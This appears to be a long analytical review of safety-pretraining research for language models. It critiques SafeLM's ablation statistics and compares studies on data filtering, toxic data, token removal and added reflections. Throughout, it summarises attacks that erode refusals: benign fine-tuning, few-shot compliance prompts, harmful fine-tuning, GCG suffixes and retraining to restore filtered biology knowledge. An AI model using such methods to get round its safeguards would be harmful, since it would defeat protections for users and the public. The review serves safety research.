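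The claim still fails when rephrasing is measured against raw data, as the paper does. Moral education then has a larger effect than rephrasing as a share of the previous ASR (20.3% against 13.4%) and in log-odds (0.29 against 0.23), and an almost equal effect in percentage points. Refusal dialogues still have a larger effect than moral education on all three scales.

The model with moral-education texts has the lowest ASR in the figure, at 20.0%, but its training data also includes every earlier component. In a series that adds components one at a time, the last model has the lowest ASR whenever the last component helps at all. If the team had added moral-education texts before refusal dialogues, the final model would have had the same training data, and the team might have credited refusals in the heading instead. The paper also calls 20.0% "the lowest in our study". It is the lowest among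 the five models in the figure, but the tagged model's ASR is lower.

Maini and colleagues interpret the result as a move "from rule-following to reasoning" and suggest that the model starts to internalise ethical principles. The ASR result could also come simply from training on more safety text. Separating the two explanations would require training a model on extra dialogues in place of the articles, and perhaps asking the models to explain why a request is harmful.

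### How much could be due to chance

The paper doesn't report error bars for the ablation, the number of harmful requests used to compute each ASR, or the number of models trained for each condition. The training configuration that locuslab published for the released model lists one random seed, 42. A single run per condition would be normal at this scale, given the cost of pretraining, but it would leave no way to measure how much the results vary between runs.

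The number of requests alone sets a minimum for the uncertainty. The next table gives the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) for two assumed test sizes, treating every answer as independent.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error with 300 requests | Standard error with 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Rephrasing | 10.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
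| Refusal dialogues | 8.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Moral education | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Tags and accompanying changes | 11.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Refusal step minus moral-education step | 3.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. With 300 requests, both the rise after filtering and the fall after moral education would be smaller than that. With 1,000, every step would be larger, but the rise after filtering would be only slightly so. That rise is therefore the least certain step in the series, although much of the paper's argument against simple data removal depends on it.

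The evidence for the ranking of the components is weaker still. Even with 1,000 requests, the 3.4-point gap between the refusal and moral-education steps is only as large as its standard error. Both steps are measured from the same model, whose ASR is 25.1%, so an error in that figure would make one step look larger and the other smaller. If the true ASR were 27%, the refusal step would be 6.6 points and the moral-education step 7.0. The published numbers contradict the paper's heading, but they don't firmly establish the opposite ranking.

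These standard errors may be somewhat too large, because all the models answered the same requests. If some requests are easier than others for every model to refuse, comparing the models request by request would be more precise, but the paper doesn't provide the individual answers needed to do this.

Differences between training runs would have the opposite effect. Two models trained on the same data from different starting weights can have different ASRs, and the order of examples in instruction tuning or in the mathematics training could also matter. Repeating only the two later stages would take little compute and would show part of this variation. The choice of tag rate also adds a bias, though probably a small one. The team tried inserting tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions and chose 5% because it gave the lowest ASR, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than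 it would on a second test.

In their follow-up, Sam and colleagues report a standard deviation over five seeds for ordinary decoding and describe the SafeBeam results as deterministic. If the seeds came from five separately trained models, the SafeBeam results would vary too. The seeds therefore capture randomness in how a finished model picks its words, and the follow-up doesn't measure variation between pretraining runs.

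### The models that are missing

Rephrasing, refusal dialogues and moral education can be added to the filtered corpus in eight combinations, counting the filtered corpus alone. The series includes four of these and leaves out refusal dialogues alone, moral education alone, rephrasing plus moral education, and refusal dialogues plus moral education.

Together, the three components lower ASR from 43.8% to 20.0%, a fall of 23.8 points, regardless of the order in which they are added. The order does affect how much of that fall is credited to each component, and the team published only one of the six possible orders. Moral education may have been credited with only 5.1 points because it was added last, after the dialogues on which its articles are based. Alone, the articles might have lowered ASR by much more, or by less if they help only a model also trained on the dialogues.

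The six models also do not include one trained on the raw corpus with refusal dialogues and moral-education texts added. ASR was higher after filtering alone, so a developer might reasonably consider skipping that step and only adding the new texts, but the ablation does not test this. The tagged model comes closest, since it trains on original harmful text and has the lowest ASR, but the harmful passages in its data are marked with tags.

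The five ablation figures appear in the first version of the paper, dated 23 April 2025. Maini and colleagues presented a later version at NeurIPS 2025, and its abstract repeats the fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. An October 2025 copy of the team's project page lists no additional ablations. The team provides the safety classifier, RefuseWeb and the moral-education texts for download there and promises to release the training code later. SafeWeb is also public, so another group could get most of the data it would need to train the four missing models, but it would have to choose the mixing proportions itself.

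The follow-up by Sam and colleagues reuses the datasets but doesn't fill these gaps. It varies when in pretraining the team introduces the safety data: at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The model that never receives the safety data trains only on safe text, so it roughly corresponds to score-0-only. The model trained on the untagged recipe from the start roughly corresponds to the one with moral education. Introducing the data at the start or after 20% of the tokens worked best after benign fine-tuning and with ordinary decoding. This agrees with the overall direction of the SafeLM series, but the team introduces all the components together, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributes.

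### Why the ranking comes from fine-tuned models

Right after instruction tuning, before the mathematics training, all of Maini and colleagues' models had an ASR near zero, so comparing them at that stage would not have ranked the components reliably. The raw-data model's ASR was 1.6%, which would mean 16 harmful answers in a test of 1,000 requests. A component that halved that rate would prevent eight of them, a difference of 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.5.

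After training on school mathematics, the models' ASRs ranged from 8.4% to 43.8%. Because all the models started near zero, their final ASRs essentially measure how much refusal behaviour they lost. The paper describes this stage inaccurately in two places. It says that the standard model's ASR nearly quadrupled, but it rose about 24-fold, from 1.6% to 38.8%. It also says that safety-pretrained models had only a marginal increase. That might describe the tagged model, which ended at 8.4%, but the untagged model ended at 20.0%, giving a harmful answer to one request in five.

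ASR is an imperfect measure of lost refusals, because the judge also counts very short answers as safe. Training on brief solutions to mathematics problems could make a model's answers shorter, which might lower its ASR even if it never refuses. The ablation doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts, so it is unclear whether this affected some models more than others.

Other tests could rank the components without any fine-tuning. On unfinished harmful passages, the base models had an ASR of 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining, but Maini and colleagues report no results for the intermediate models on that test. Attacks with optimised suffixes, which Sam and colleagues used in the follow-up, can also expose differences that direct requests miss. The component that best preserves refusals during fine-tuning may not help most in either of these tests.

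### General ability along the series

The team also checked whether the safety data made the models less capable, using nine standard tests of reasoning, factual recall, common sense and mathematics. The table gives the average over all nine and the individual results for three: TriviaQA (factual recall), GSM8K (mathematics) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

| Model | Average of nine tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Winogrande |
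|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 42.8% | 35.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| Score-0-only | 42.7% | 34.6% | 5.7% | 58.6% |
| With rephrasing | 43.5% | 33.0% | 7.7% | 61.2% |
| With refusal dialogues and moral education | 42.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 60.6% |

The averages stay within 0.8 points of each other, which supports the paper's claim that these changes do little damage to general ability. But this evidence is limited, because two-ninths of the average comes from two tests on which a model this small has little ability to lose. The models score between 18.8% and 20.9% on a common-sense test with five answer options, where guessing would give 20%, and between 27.1% and 28.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options, where guessing would give 25%.

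The average score rose after rephrasing mostly because of gains on Winogrande and GSM8K. Maini and colleagues argue that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual coverage, and that rephrasing preserves key facts. On TriviaQA, however, filtering lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, and the model with rephrasing scored another 1.6 points lower. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, so it may miss the facts that strict filtering removes, such as details of historical atrocities. Still, the result offers no evidence that rephrasing restored lost knowledge.

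GSM8K accuracy then fell from 7.7% to 4.7% when refusal dialogues and moral education were added. The capability table has no row for refusal dialogues without moral education, so the fall can't be attributed to either one alone. With accuracy this low, the fall may also be noise.

The table has no row for the tagged model either. In the conference abstract, Maini and colleagues report the 8.4% ASR alongside "no performance degradation on general tasks". But the 8.4% is for the recipe with tags, and the preprint gives capability results only up to the recipe without them, which has an ASR of 20.0%. Training on tagged harmful text could have raised or lowered general ability.

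## Filtering: what removal alone does

In the SafeLM series, the attack success rate (ASR) after benign fine-tuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8% when the team removed every page with a safety score above 0. Other teams have removed harmful text from pretraining data and found clear safety benefits. These results differ largely because the teams had different aims. Some filter so that a model can't provide facts that a user could misuse, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, while others want a model that complies less often with harmful requests of any kind.

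### Knowledge and willingness

An attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful task and is able to do it. For a given set of requests:

ASR = share of requests the model attempts × share of attempts that produce something harmful

Filtering can change the share of requests that a model attempts, the share of attempts that succeed, or both. In two invented cases, filtering raises the share of requests attempted from 40% to 50%. In the first, the requests are for laboratory procedures, and filtering also cuts the share of attempts that produce something usable from 80% to 40%. ASR falls from 32% to 20%, even though the model refuses less often. In the second, the requests are for insulting messages, which almost any fluent model can write. Because 95% of attempts succeed with or without filtering, ASR rises from 38% to 47.5%.

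Most filtering studies measure either a model's knowledge or its willingness to help with harmful requests, but not both. A multiple-choice virology exam tests what a model knows, but not whether it would refuse to help someone misuse that knowledge. The harmful requests in SafeLM's tests mostly measure willingness, because many of them need no specialist knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) suggest that filtering seems to work in some studies and fail in others because some target knowledge and others target what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a developer can find and remove them. Propensities don't depend on precise facts, so they expect filtering to do little against them. They present this explanation as speculation,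 and their main experiments test only the part about knowledge.

### Keeping one dangerous subject out of the corpus

*Deep Ignorance*, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without text related to biological weapons. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and question-answering data.

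A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive areas of biology, producing a list of 6,178 terms for the filter. The strong filter removed any document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final phase it used a classifier to recheck flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

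The list of terms caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set that included web pages, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. The strong filter therefore also removed a lot of harmless biology. To keep the amount of training equal, the team trained the filtered models on some of the remaining documents more than once.

They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Three other language models could answer 405 of its questions from the answer options alone. The last column excludes those questions.

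| Model | All questions | Without the guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The strong filter cut the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing by nearly half. On a version of the test that hides the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The weak and strong filters had almost the same effect, but they differed only in the last eleventh of training, so this is a limited test of how much strictness matters.

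The filtered models might have scored badly because the filter had removed practice with exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, which they first filtered with the same list of terms. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap of nearly ten points between them remained. The two models differed little in general ability. The unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU and the weakly filtered one 44.7%, but the filtered model led on three other tests, slightly on two and by two points on the third.

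The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering resisted this retraining better than any post-training safeguard in the comparison. The attack was small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run many more, and they expect good training material to be harder to obtain. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its tests and datasets.

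Training the filtered models on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, and their scores on the biology test were unchanged after more than 10,000 steps on Wikipedia text. Unrelated text can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain, but it can weaken the model's habit of refusing. SafeLM's comparison model, for example, lost much of its refusal behaviour after training on school mathematics.

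These models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering made them easier or harder to teach to refuse.

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They kept the number of documents the same by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger pool. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. The drop is small in absolute terms, but it is a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They found no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless abilities. They didn't measure refusals, and they left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

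Chen and colleagues' results also show that it is hard to judge a filter by its accuracy alone. A classifier that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content scored best on their synthetic test documents. But when they used a prompted classifier to recheck documents flagged by a smaller, fine-tuned classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. SafeLM's developers tested their filter on real web pages, but they used another language model's labels to measure its accuracy, so a milder version of the problem remains.

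### Adding other safeguards to a filtered model

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive biology papers and put them to filtered models with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

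They then added circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking did much worse on the questions, even when given the abstract. The combination was also better than filtering alone at resisting two other attacks, one that put worked examples in the prompt and one that directly altered the model's internal activity.

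The two safeguards complement each other because they fail under different conditions. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the team trained the models on Wikipedia text, but filtering still worked after the same training. Circuit breaking worked well against information supplied in the prompt, while filtering had no effect on it. Both safeguards failed, separately and combined, against an attack that fine-tuned the model on biology papers and then also gave it the abstract.

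The team also tried a different addition, closer to SafeLM's approach of replacing text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with false information and mixed the results into the final phase of training, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This brought no clear benefit and often raised scores on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers still familiarised the model with the subject, which helped it pick plausible answers. If so, a developer who filters to keep a model ignorant has reason to be careful with any replacement text. SafeLM's rephrasing, by contrast, tries to preserve the facts.

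### The case for keeping some harmful text

Maini and colleagues explain that ASR is higher after filtering because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. A model trained on text about fraud can recognise a request for help with it, which gives refusal examples in post-training more to build on than if the model had never encountered the subject.

The SafeLM ablation doesn't test this explanation. The 5-point rise could be chance or a side effect of losing so much ordinary text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly by varying the amount of toxic text while keeping the clean text constant.

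Their hypothesis concerns how a model represents concepts. A language model encodes many features of text, such as topic, tone or grammatical number, as directions in the space of its internal activity. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

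Each v is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction). If toxicity is strongly entangled with informal speech, for example, suppressing toxicity also damages the model's informal writing. In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and became less entangled as its share of the data grew. By analogy, a language model might need to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately.

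To test this on language, they trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 20 to 26 billion tokens. The clean text came from C4, a filtered web corpus, and the toxic text from the forum 4chan. The toxic share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two training runs at each level. They then tried several ways to make the trained models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction as it generates text, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

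The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. Toxicity is an automatic rating, from 0 to 100, of how the models continued prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means its general ability got worse.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
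|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Toxic data made the untreated model worse by 8 points but the weakly steered model better by 20. The interaction is about −28 points, and because the effect changes direction, the existence of the interaction doesn't depend on the scale of measurement. A team that tested only base models would conclude that it should filter out the 4chan text, even though keeping that text improves a weakly steered model.

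Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model than to the clean model, raising its loss to 3.23, so part of its very low toxicity may reflect worse writing. The 4chan model under weak steering is better evidence. It was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering (16.3 against 19.8) and had a much lower loss (2.65 against 2.88). On a second set of prompts, the two models were nearly tied. The 4chan model had a toxicity of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the clean model had a toxicity of 13.3 and a loss of 2.88 under strong steering.

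The supervised fine-tuning row is the most relevant to SafeLM, whose post-training is supervised. In that row, the toxic data lowered toxicity by only 1.7 points. However, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on general instruction datasets, while SafeLM's post-training includes many refusal examples, which might make more use of what a model has learned about harm.

They also ran one test of compliance with harmful requests, using the GCG suffix attack on 200 requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The standard error of that 7.5-point difference is about 5 points, so it could easily be chance, and the strongly steered model's damaged writing may have helped lower its rate.

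Under steering, toxicity was lowest when toxic data made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the level of the clean model. A forum full of slurs is also very different from the pages that SafeLM's filter removed, some of which mentioned alcohol only casually, and C4 itself still contains some toxic text. The experiment therefore supports adding a moderate amount of concentrated toxic text to a fairly clean corpus, if strong control methods follow. It doesn't show that removing mildly unsafe pages makes a model less safe.

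### An attempt to test willingness on SafeLM's models

To test their idea that filtering does little to reduce a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of SafeLM's instruction-tuned models, which they describe as a baseline and a filtered model. The attacks included putting examples of compliance in the prompt (a few-shot attack) and fine-tuning the model on 3,900 harmful examples. They then gave each model 250 harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded how fully each response attempted the request and how well it succeeded. In the table, 0 is safest.

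| Attack | Baseline | "Filtered" model | Baseline with circuit breaking | "Filtered" model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Few-shot | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Without circuit breaking, the "filtered" model did worse than the baseline under the few-shot attack and about the same after fine-tuning. With circuit breaking, it did better than the baseline in both tests. However, when circuit breaking included adversarial training, the "filtered" model again did worse under the few-shot attack, scoring 0.70 to the baseline's 0.09.

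These results can't show what filtering does, because the "filtered" model seems to have had much more than filtering. Its checkpoint name lists pages scored 0, rephrased pages scored 1 to 3, refusals made from pages scored 4 and 5, and metadata at 5%, which matches the rate at which Maini and colleagues inserted harmfulness tags. The model therefore seems to have been trained with SafeLM's complete tagged recipe. The baseline's checkpoint name also includes "gsm", the usual abbreviation for the school mathematics data, while the filtered model's doesn't. If only the baseline had already been through the mathematics training, the two models also differed in how much refusal behaviour they had lost before the attacks began.

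The few-shot result is still a useful warning about the combined recipe, because examples in the prompt led the model to comply with harmful requests even though it had resisted them without an attack. But it adds little to SafeLM's own ablation as evidence about filtering and willingness.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured knowledge and refusals in the same models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to make models bad at medicine without affecting biology and other subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text that SafeLM also uses.

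They compared three ways of filtering:

- Document filtering drops a whole page if a classifier judges it to be medical.
- Masking keeps the page intact but doesn't train the model to predict the medical words. The model still reads them as context for the words that follow.
- Removal also hides the medical words from the model, by putting a placeholder token where each one stood.

In the sentence "The nurse moved the catheter before lunch", masking leaves "catheter" in the input when the model predicts "before lunch", but training never rewards the model for predicting "catheter". Removal replaces the word with a placeholder in the input.

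The token classifier found medical words in about 77% of documents. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the words in those were medical. Document filtering therefore discards much non-medical text and leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

For the largest models, removal had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start.

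Removal was also the hardest method to undo. Rathi and Radford retrained the largest models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model. Compared with a model treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining, this took 13 times as many tokens after removal, three times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

The refusal test used chat models with 1.8 billion parameters, which were trained further to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer general questions normally. This training was repeated with three random seeds, and the resulting models were tested on new questions of both kinds.

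| Pretraining data | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical words removed | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical words masked | Slightly below the baseline | Almost none |
| Medical documents filtered out | Only slightly more often than general questions | Frequent over-refusal |

The model that had never read medical words was the easiest to teach, although the explanation that Maini and colleagues give for SafeLM implies it should have been the hardest. Masking, which lets the model read those words, brought no gain over the baseline.

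Rathi and Radford think the model trained with removal learns a simple rule, which is to refuse when a question contains words it wasn't trained on. Two further tests fit this explanation. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But small models trained with token filtering were much worse than the baseline at distinguishing two fields within medicine, neurology and infectious disease.

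This also explains the masking result. A model trained with masking has seen medical words many times as context, so they are familiar to it. The result for document filtering is less certain because it depended on the form of the refusal. When the team trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, document filtering caused little over-refusal and did only slightly worse than the baseline, while removal still did much better.

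Refusing requests that contain unfamiliar words would help much less against most of the requests in SafeLM's tests. A request for a threatening letter, for example, uses ordinary words, all of which a model would have seen in harmless text. Rathi and Radford make the same point about toxicity and conclude that their findings don't contradict earlier work on toxic data. Their test also requires the model to refuse an entire subject, whereas a developer usually wants a model to explain how doctors treat anthrax but not how to grow it. They didn't test whether the model still refuses after benign fine-tuning.

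### Differences that could reconcile the findings

The studies differ in at least five ways, and researchers have tested some of these more directly than others.

| Difference | Tested so far | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of the filter | Rathi and Radford filtered 3% to 50% of tokens and measured knowledge; Li and colleagues varied the toxic share from 0% to 25% | Refusals after removing only the worst pages, compared with removing every flagged page |
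| Breadth of the subject | No direct comparison | One narrow subject against many, with the same amount of text removed |
| Unit removed | Rathi and Radford compared words with documents, for both knowledge and refusals | Removing words from toxic or generally harmful text |
| Later training | Li and colleagues compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and steering | Refusal training of a model with a dangerous subject filtered out, followed by benign fine-tuning |
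| Outcome measured | Rathi and Radford measured knowledge and refusals in the same models, for medicine | Both outcomes for a subject that is actually dangerous |

The studies differ in both how broadly they filtered and what they measured, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their contrasting results. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues filtered narrow subjects and measured knowledge, while Maini and colleagues filtered a wide range of unsafe text and measured compliance. Filtering may reduce a model's knowledge but not its willingness to comply, as O'Brien and colleagues propose in *Deep Ignorance*. It may also be that narrow filters work and broad ones have harmful side effects.

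The medical experiment somewhat supports the second reading, because a narrow filter made refusals easier to teach. It shows at least that filtering can help reduce a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests when the subject has its own vocabulary, which is true of virology but much less so of harassment or fraud.

SafeLM's removal of whole pages, rather than smaller units of text, probably doesn't explain the rise in its ASR. In the medical experiment, document filtering gave the worst results when refusals were written as sentences, but the main problem there was that the model refused too much, whereas SafeLM's filtered model complied too often.

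The effect of filtering depends on later training. In the toxicity experiment, the benefit of including 4chan text ranged from under 2 points with supervised fine-tuning to 20 points with weak steering. A developer therefore needs to know what will follow filtering to choose a filter sensibly.

The strictness of the filter is the least explored explanation for the higher ASR of SafeLM's score-0-only model. Keeping only pages scored 0 removed mild and wrongly flagged pages along with the worst ones. Training a model on everything except pages scored 4 and 5 would show whether the higher ASR comes from missing harmful text or from the loss of ordinary writing.

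The *Deep Ignorance* team has released both its filtered and unfiltered models, so another group could test with little extra work how a model's knowledge of a harm affects its willingness to help with it. The group could teach both models to refuse dangerous biology questions, train them on school mathematics and then ask the questions again. If models need to understand a harm in order to resist it, the filtered model should either learn refusal less reliably or lose it sooner. If unfamiliar vocabulary makes refusal easier, the filtered model should learn to refuse faster than the unfiltered one.

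## Rephrasing and added commentary: which part of the new text matters

When Maini and colleagues added rephrased pages to SafeLM's strictly filtered corpus, the attack success rate (ASR) after benign fine-tuning fell by 10.2 points. Rephrasing a page returns its subject to the corpus, adds an explanation of what is wrong with that subject, and replaces rough web writing with tidy model-written prose. Any of these changes could have lowered ASR, and the SafeLM experiments don't separate them. Two projects from 2026 offer indirect evidence, because their developers keep the original pages and add short comments to them, so they can vary the comment without changing the page.

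### What changes when a model rewrites a page

SafeLM's rewrite of the page about the Duluth lynching postcard has a parent explain the picture to a child. This changes several things at once. The rewrite drops the original wording, and the published part keeps only some of the facts. It also adds a moral explanation through the parent's remarks on racism, and changes the genre and reading level.

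The table lists ways of treating such a page and what a model would find in the corpus after each.

| Treatment | Original wording | Facts | Added moral explanation | Model-written prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the page as it is | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Remove the page | No | No | No | No |
| Neutral rewrite | No | Yes | No | Whole page |
| SafeLM's rephrasing | No | Mostly | Yes | Whole page |
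| Original with a moral comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Comment only |
| Original with a summary | Yes | Yes | No | Summary only |

SafeLM's 10.2-point fall is the difference between a model trained on rephrased versions of harmful pages and one trained with those pages removed. Neither model was trained on the harmful originals, so removing them can't explain the fall. The rephrased pages add facts, moral explanation and model-written prose all at once, so this comparison can't show which of them matters.

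### The missing control

To produce a neutral rewrite, Llama 3.1-8B would rephrase the same pages at the same length, in the same formats and for the same young readers, but without the instruction to explain why an idea is sensitive. In the example, the parent would tell the child only what the postcard shows and where and when the events happened.

Suppose a model trained on these neutral pages had an ASR of N% after benign fine-tuning. The filtered model had 43.8% and the rephrased one 33.6%, so the facts and the prose would account for 43.8 − N points and the moral explanation for N − 33.6. The explanation would contribute only 1.4 of the 10.2 points if N were 35, but 8.4 if N were 42. An even split would be hard to detect, because each half would be about 5 points, with a standard error of about 2 points in a test of 1,000 requests and 4 points in a test of 300.

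The control is hard to build because a safety-trained model may soften a page without being told to, as the sanitised summaries from SafeLM's first prompts suggest. A team would have to check the neutral versions for stray moral comments and count how many facts each one kept. Some pages, such as those full of insults, also contain few facts to report neutrally, and even a calm description distances the reader somewhat from the insults.

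Better prose could matter by itself. *Beyond Safe Data* lists synthetic rewriting among the changes to pretraining data that can substantially affect a model's general capabilities. SafeLM's small gains on Winogrande and GSM8K after rephrasing may be an example, or they may be noise. Even if the gains are real, greater capability could raise or lower ASR. A more capable model might learn more from the refusal examples in post-training, but it might also give a usable harmful answer where a weaker model would ramble.

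### First-person comments in a tenth of the corpus

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments called reflections. A language model wrote each one in the first person, as a character who holds the values in a constitution of 35 articles. Under one article, for example, people should influence each other through evidence and argument and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Each reflection relates the text before it to these values and cites articles that may be relevant. This is meant to make the character familiar during pretraining, so that post-training can turn it into the assistant.

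The corpus was a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Minder and colleagues scored every document with SafeLM's embedding classifier and treated those scoring 3 or higher, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, as harmful. They added a reflection to each harmful document and to a random sample of harmless documents with the same number of tokens, so that the character would not appear only beside harmful text. In total, they added reflections to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus.

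The reflections average 53 tokens each and make up only 0.55% of the training text. Generating them still took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining the team's larger model.

Each reflection appears at a random point in its document, after a special marker that also opens the assistant's turn in later conversations. The model learns to write the reflection from the text before it. But when the model predicts the rest of the document, the training code blocks its access to the reflection and numbers the word positions as if the reflection weren't there. The model therefore learns the document, including any harmful content, just as it would without the reflection. With SafeLM's rephrasing, by contrast, the model never trains on the original document.

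The label "harmful" is loose here too. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. Claude confirmed that score for 2.7% and rated 61% benign. The misrated documents were typically website registration records, spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. Most of the classifier's scores of 3 and 4 were also too high. Much of the text that the team treated as harmful and left out of its filtered model's training data was therefore ordinary.

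### Matching the filtered model by masking the loss

If a team replaces filtered text with new documents, it adds new content, and if it repeats documents, it gives the remaining text more weight. Minder and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving the harmful documents in the training batches and switching off the model's training signal for them. Language models learn by reducing a loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next:

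loss = −Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is a switch that is normally 1. In the filtered model, mₜ is 0 for every token of a document scored 3 or higher, so those documents don't change the model's parameters.

The filtered and untreated models therefore processed the same documents in the same order over the same number of steps. Minder and colleagues gave each masked document its own training sequence, so unlike the single words that Rathi and Radford masked, it couldn't serve as context for other text, and masking it was in practice the same as removing it. The remaining difference between the models is that the filtered one learned from about 5.5% fewer tokens.

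The filter was also much milder than SafeLM's. The classifier gave a score of 1 or 2 to about 18% of documents in Dolma 3. Minder and colleagues trained their filtered model on all of these, whereas score-0-only filtering excludes documents with those scores. They therefore tested filtering that removes little mildly unsafe text.

### Results with and without reflections

The team trained five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. At each size, one version was untreated, one used filtered data, and the other three used reflections either throughout pretraining, only in a final stage, or in both. The versions with this final stage trained for more steps than the others because the team trained them again on documents with reflections. The team then post-trained every version on the same 300,000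 conversations, with answers written in the same character's voice.

The team wrote 678 four-option questions to test whether the models had adopted the constitution's values. In one, the manager of a town composting scheme wants more households to join. The correct choice is to publish the real data on what composting achieves, while the other three rely on automatic enrolment, gifts or shame. Guessing would score 25% on the test, and the table gives the results for the smaller models.

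| Smaller model (1.7 billion parameters) | Choices that fit the constitution |
|---|---|
| Untreated | 26% |
| Filtered | 30% |
| Reflections in the final stage only | 28% |
| Reflections throughout | 37% |
| Reflections throughout and again in the final stage | 36% |

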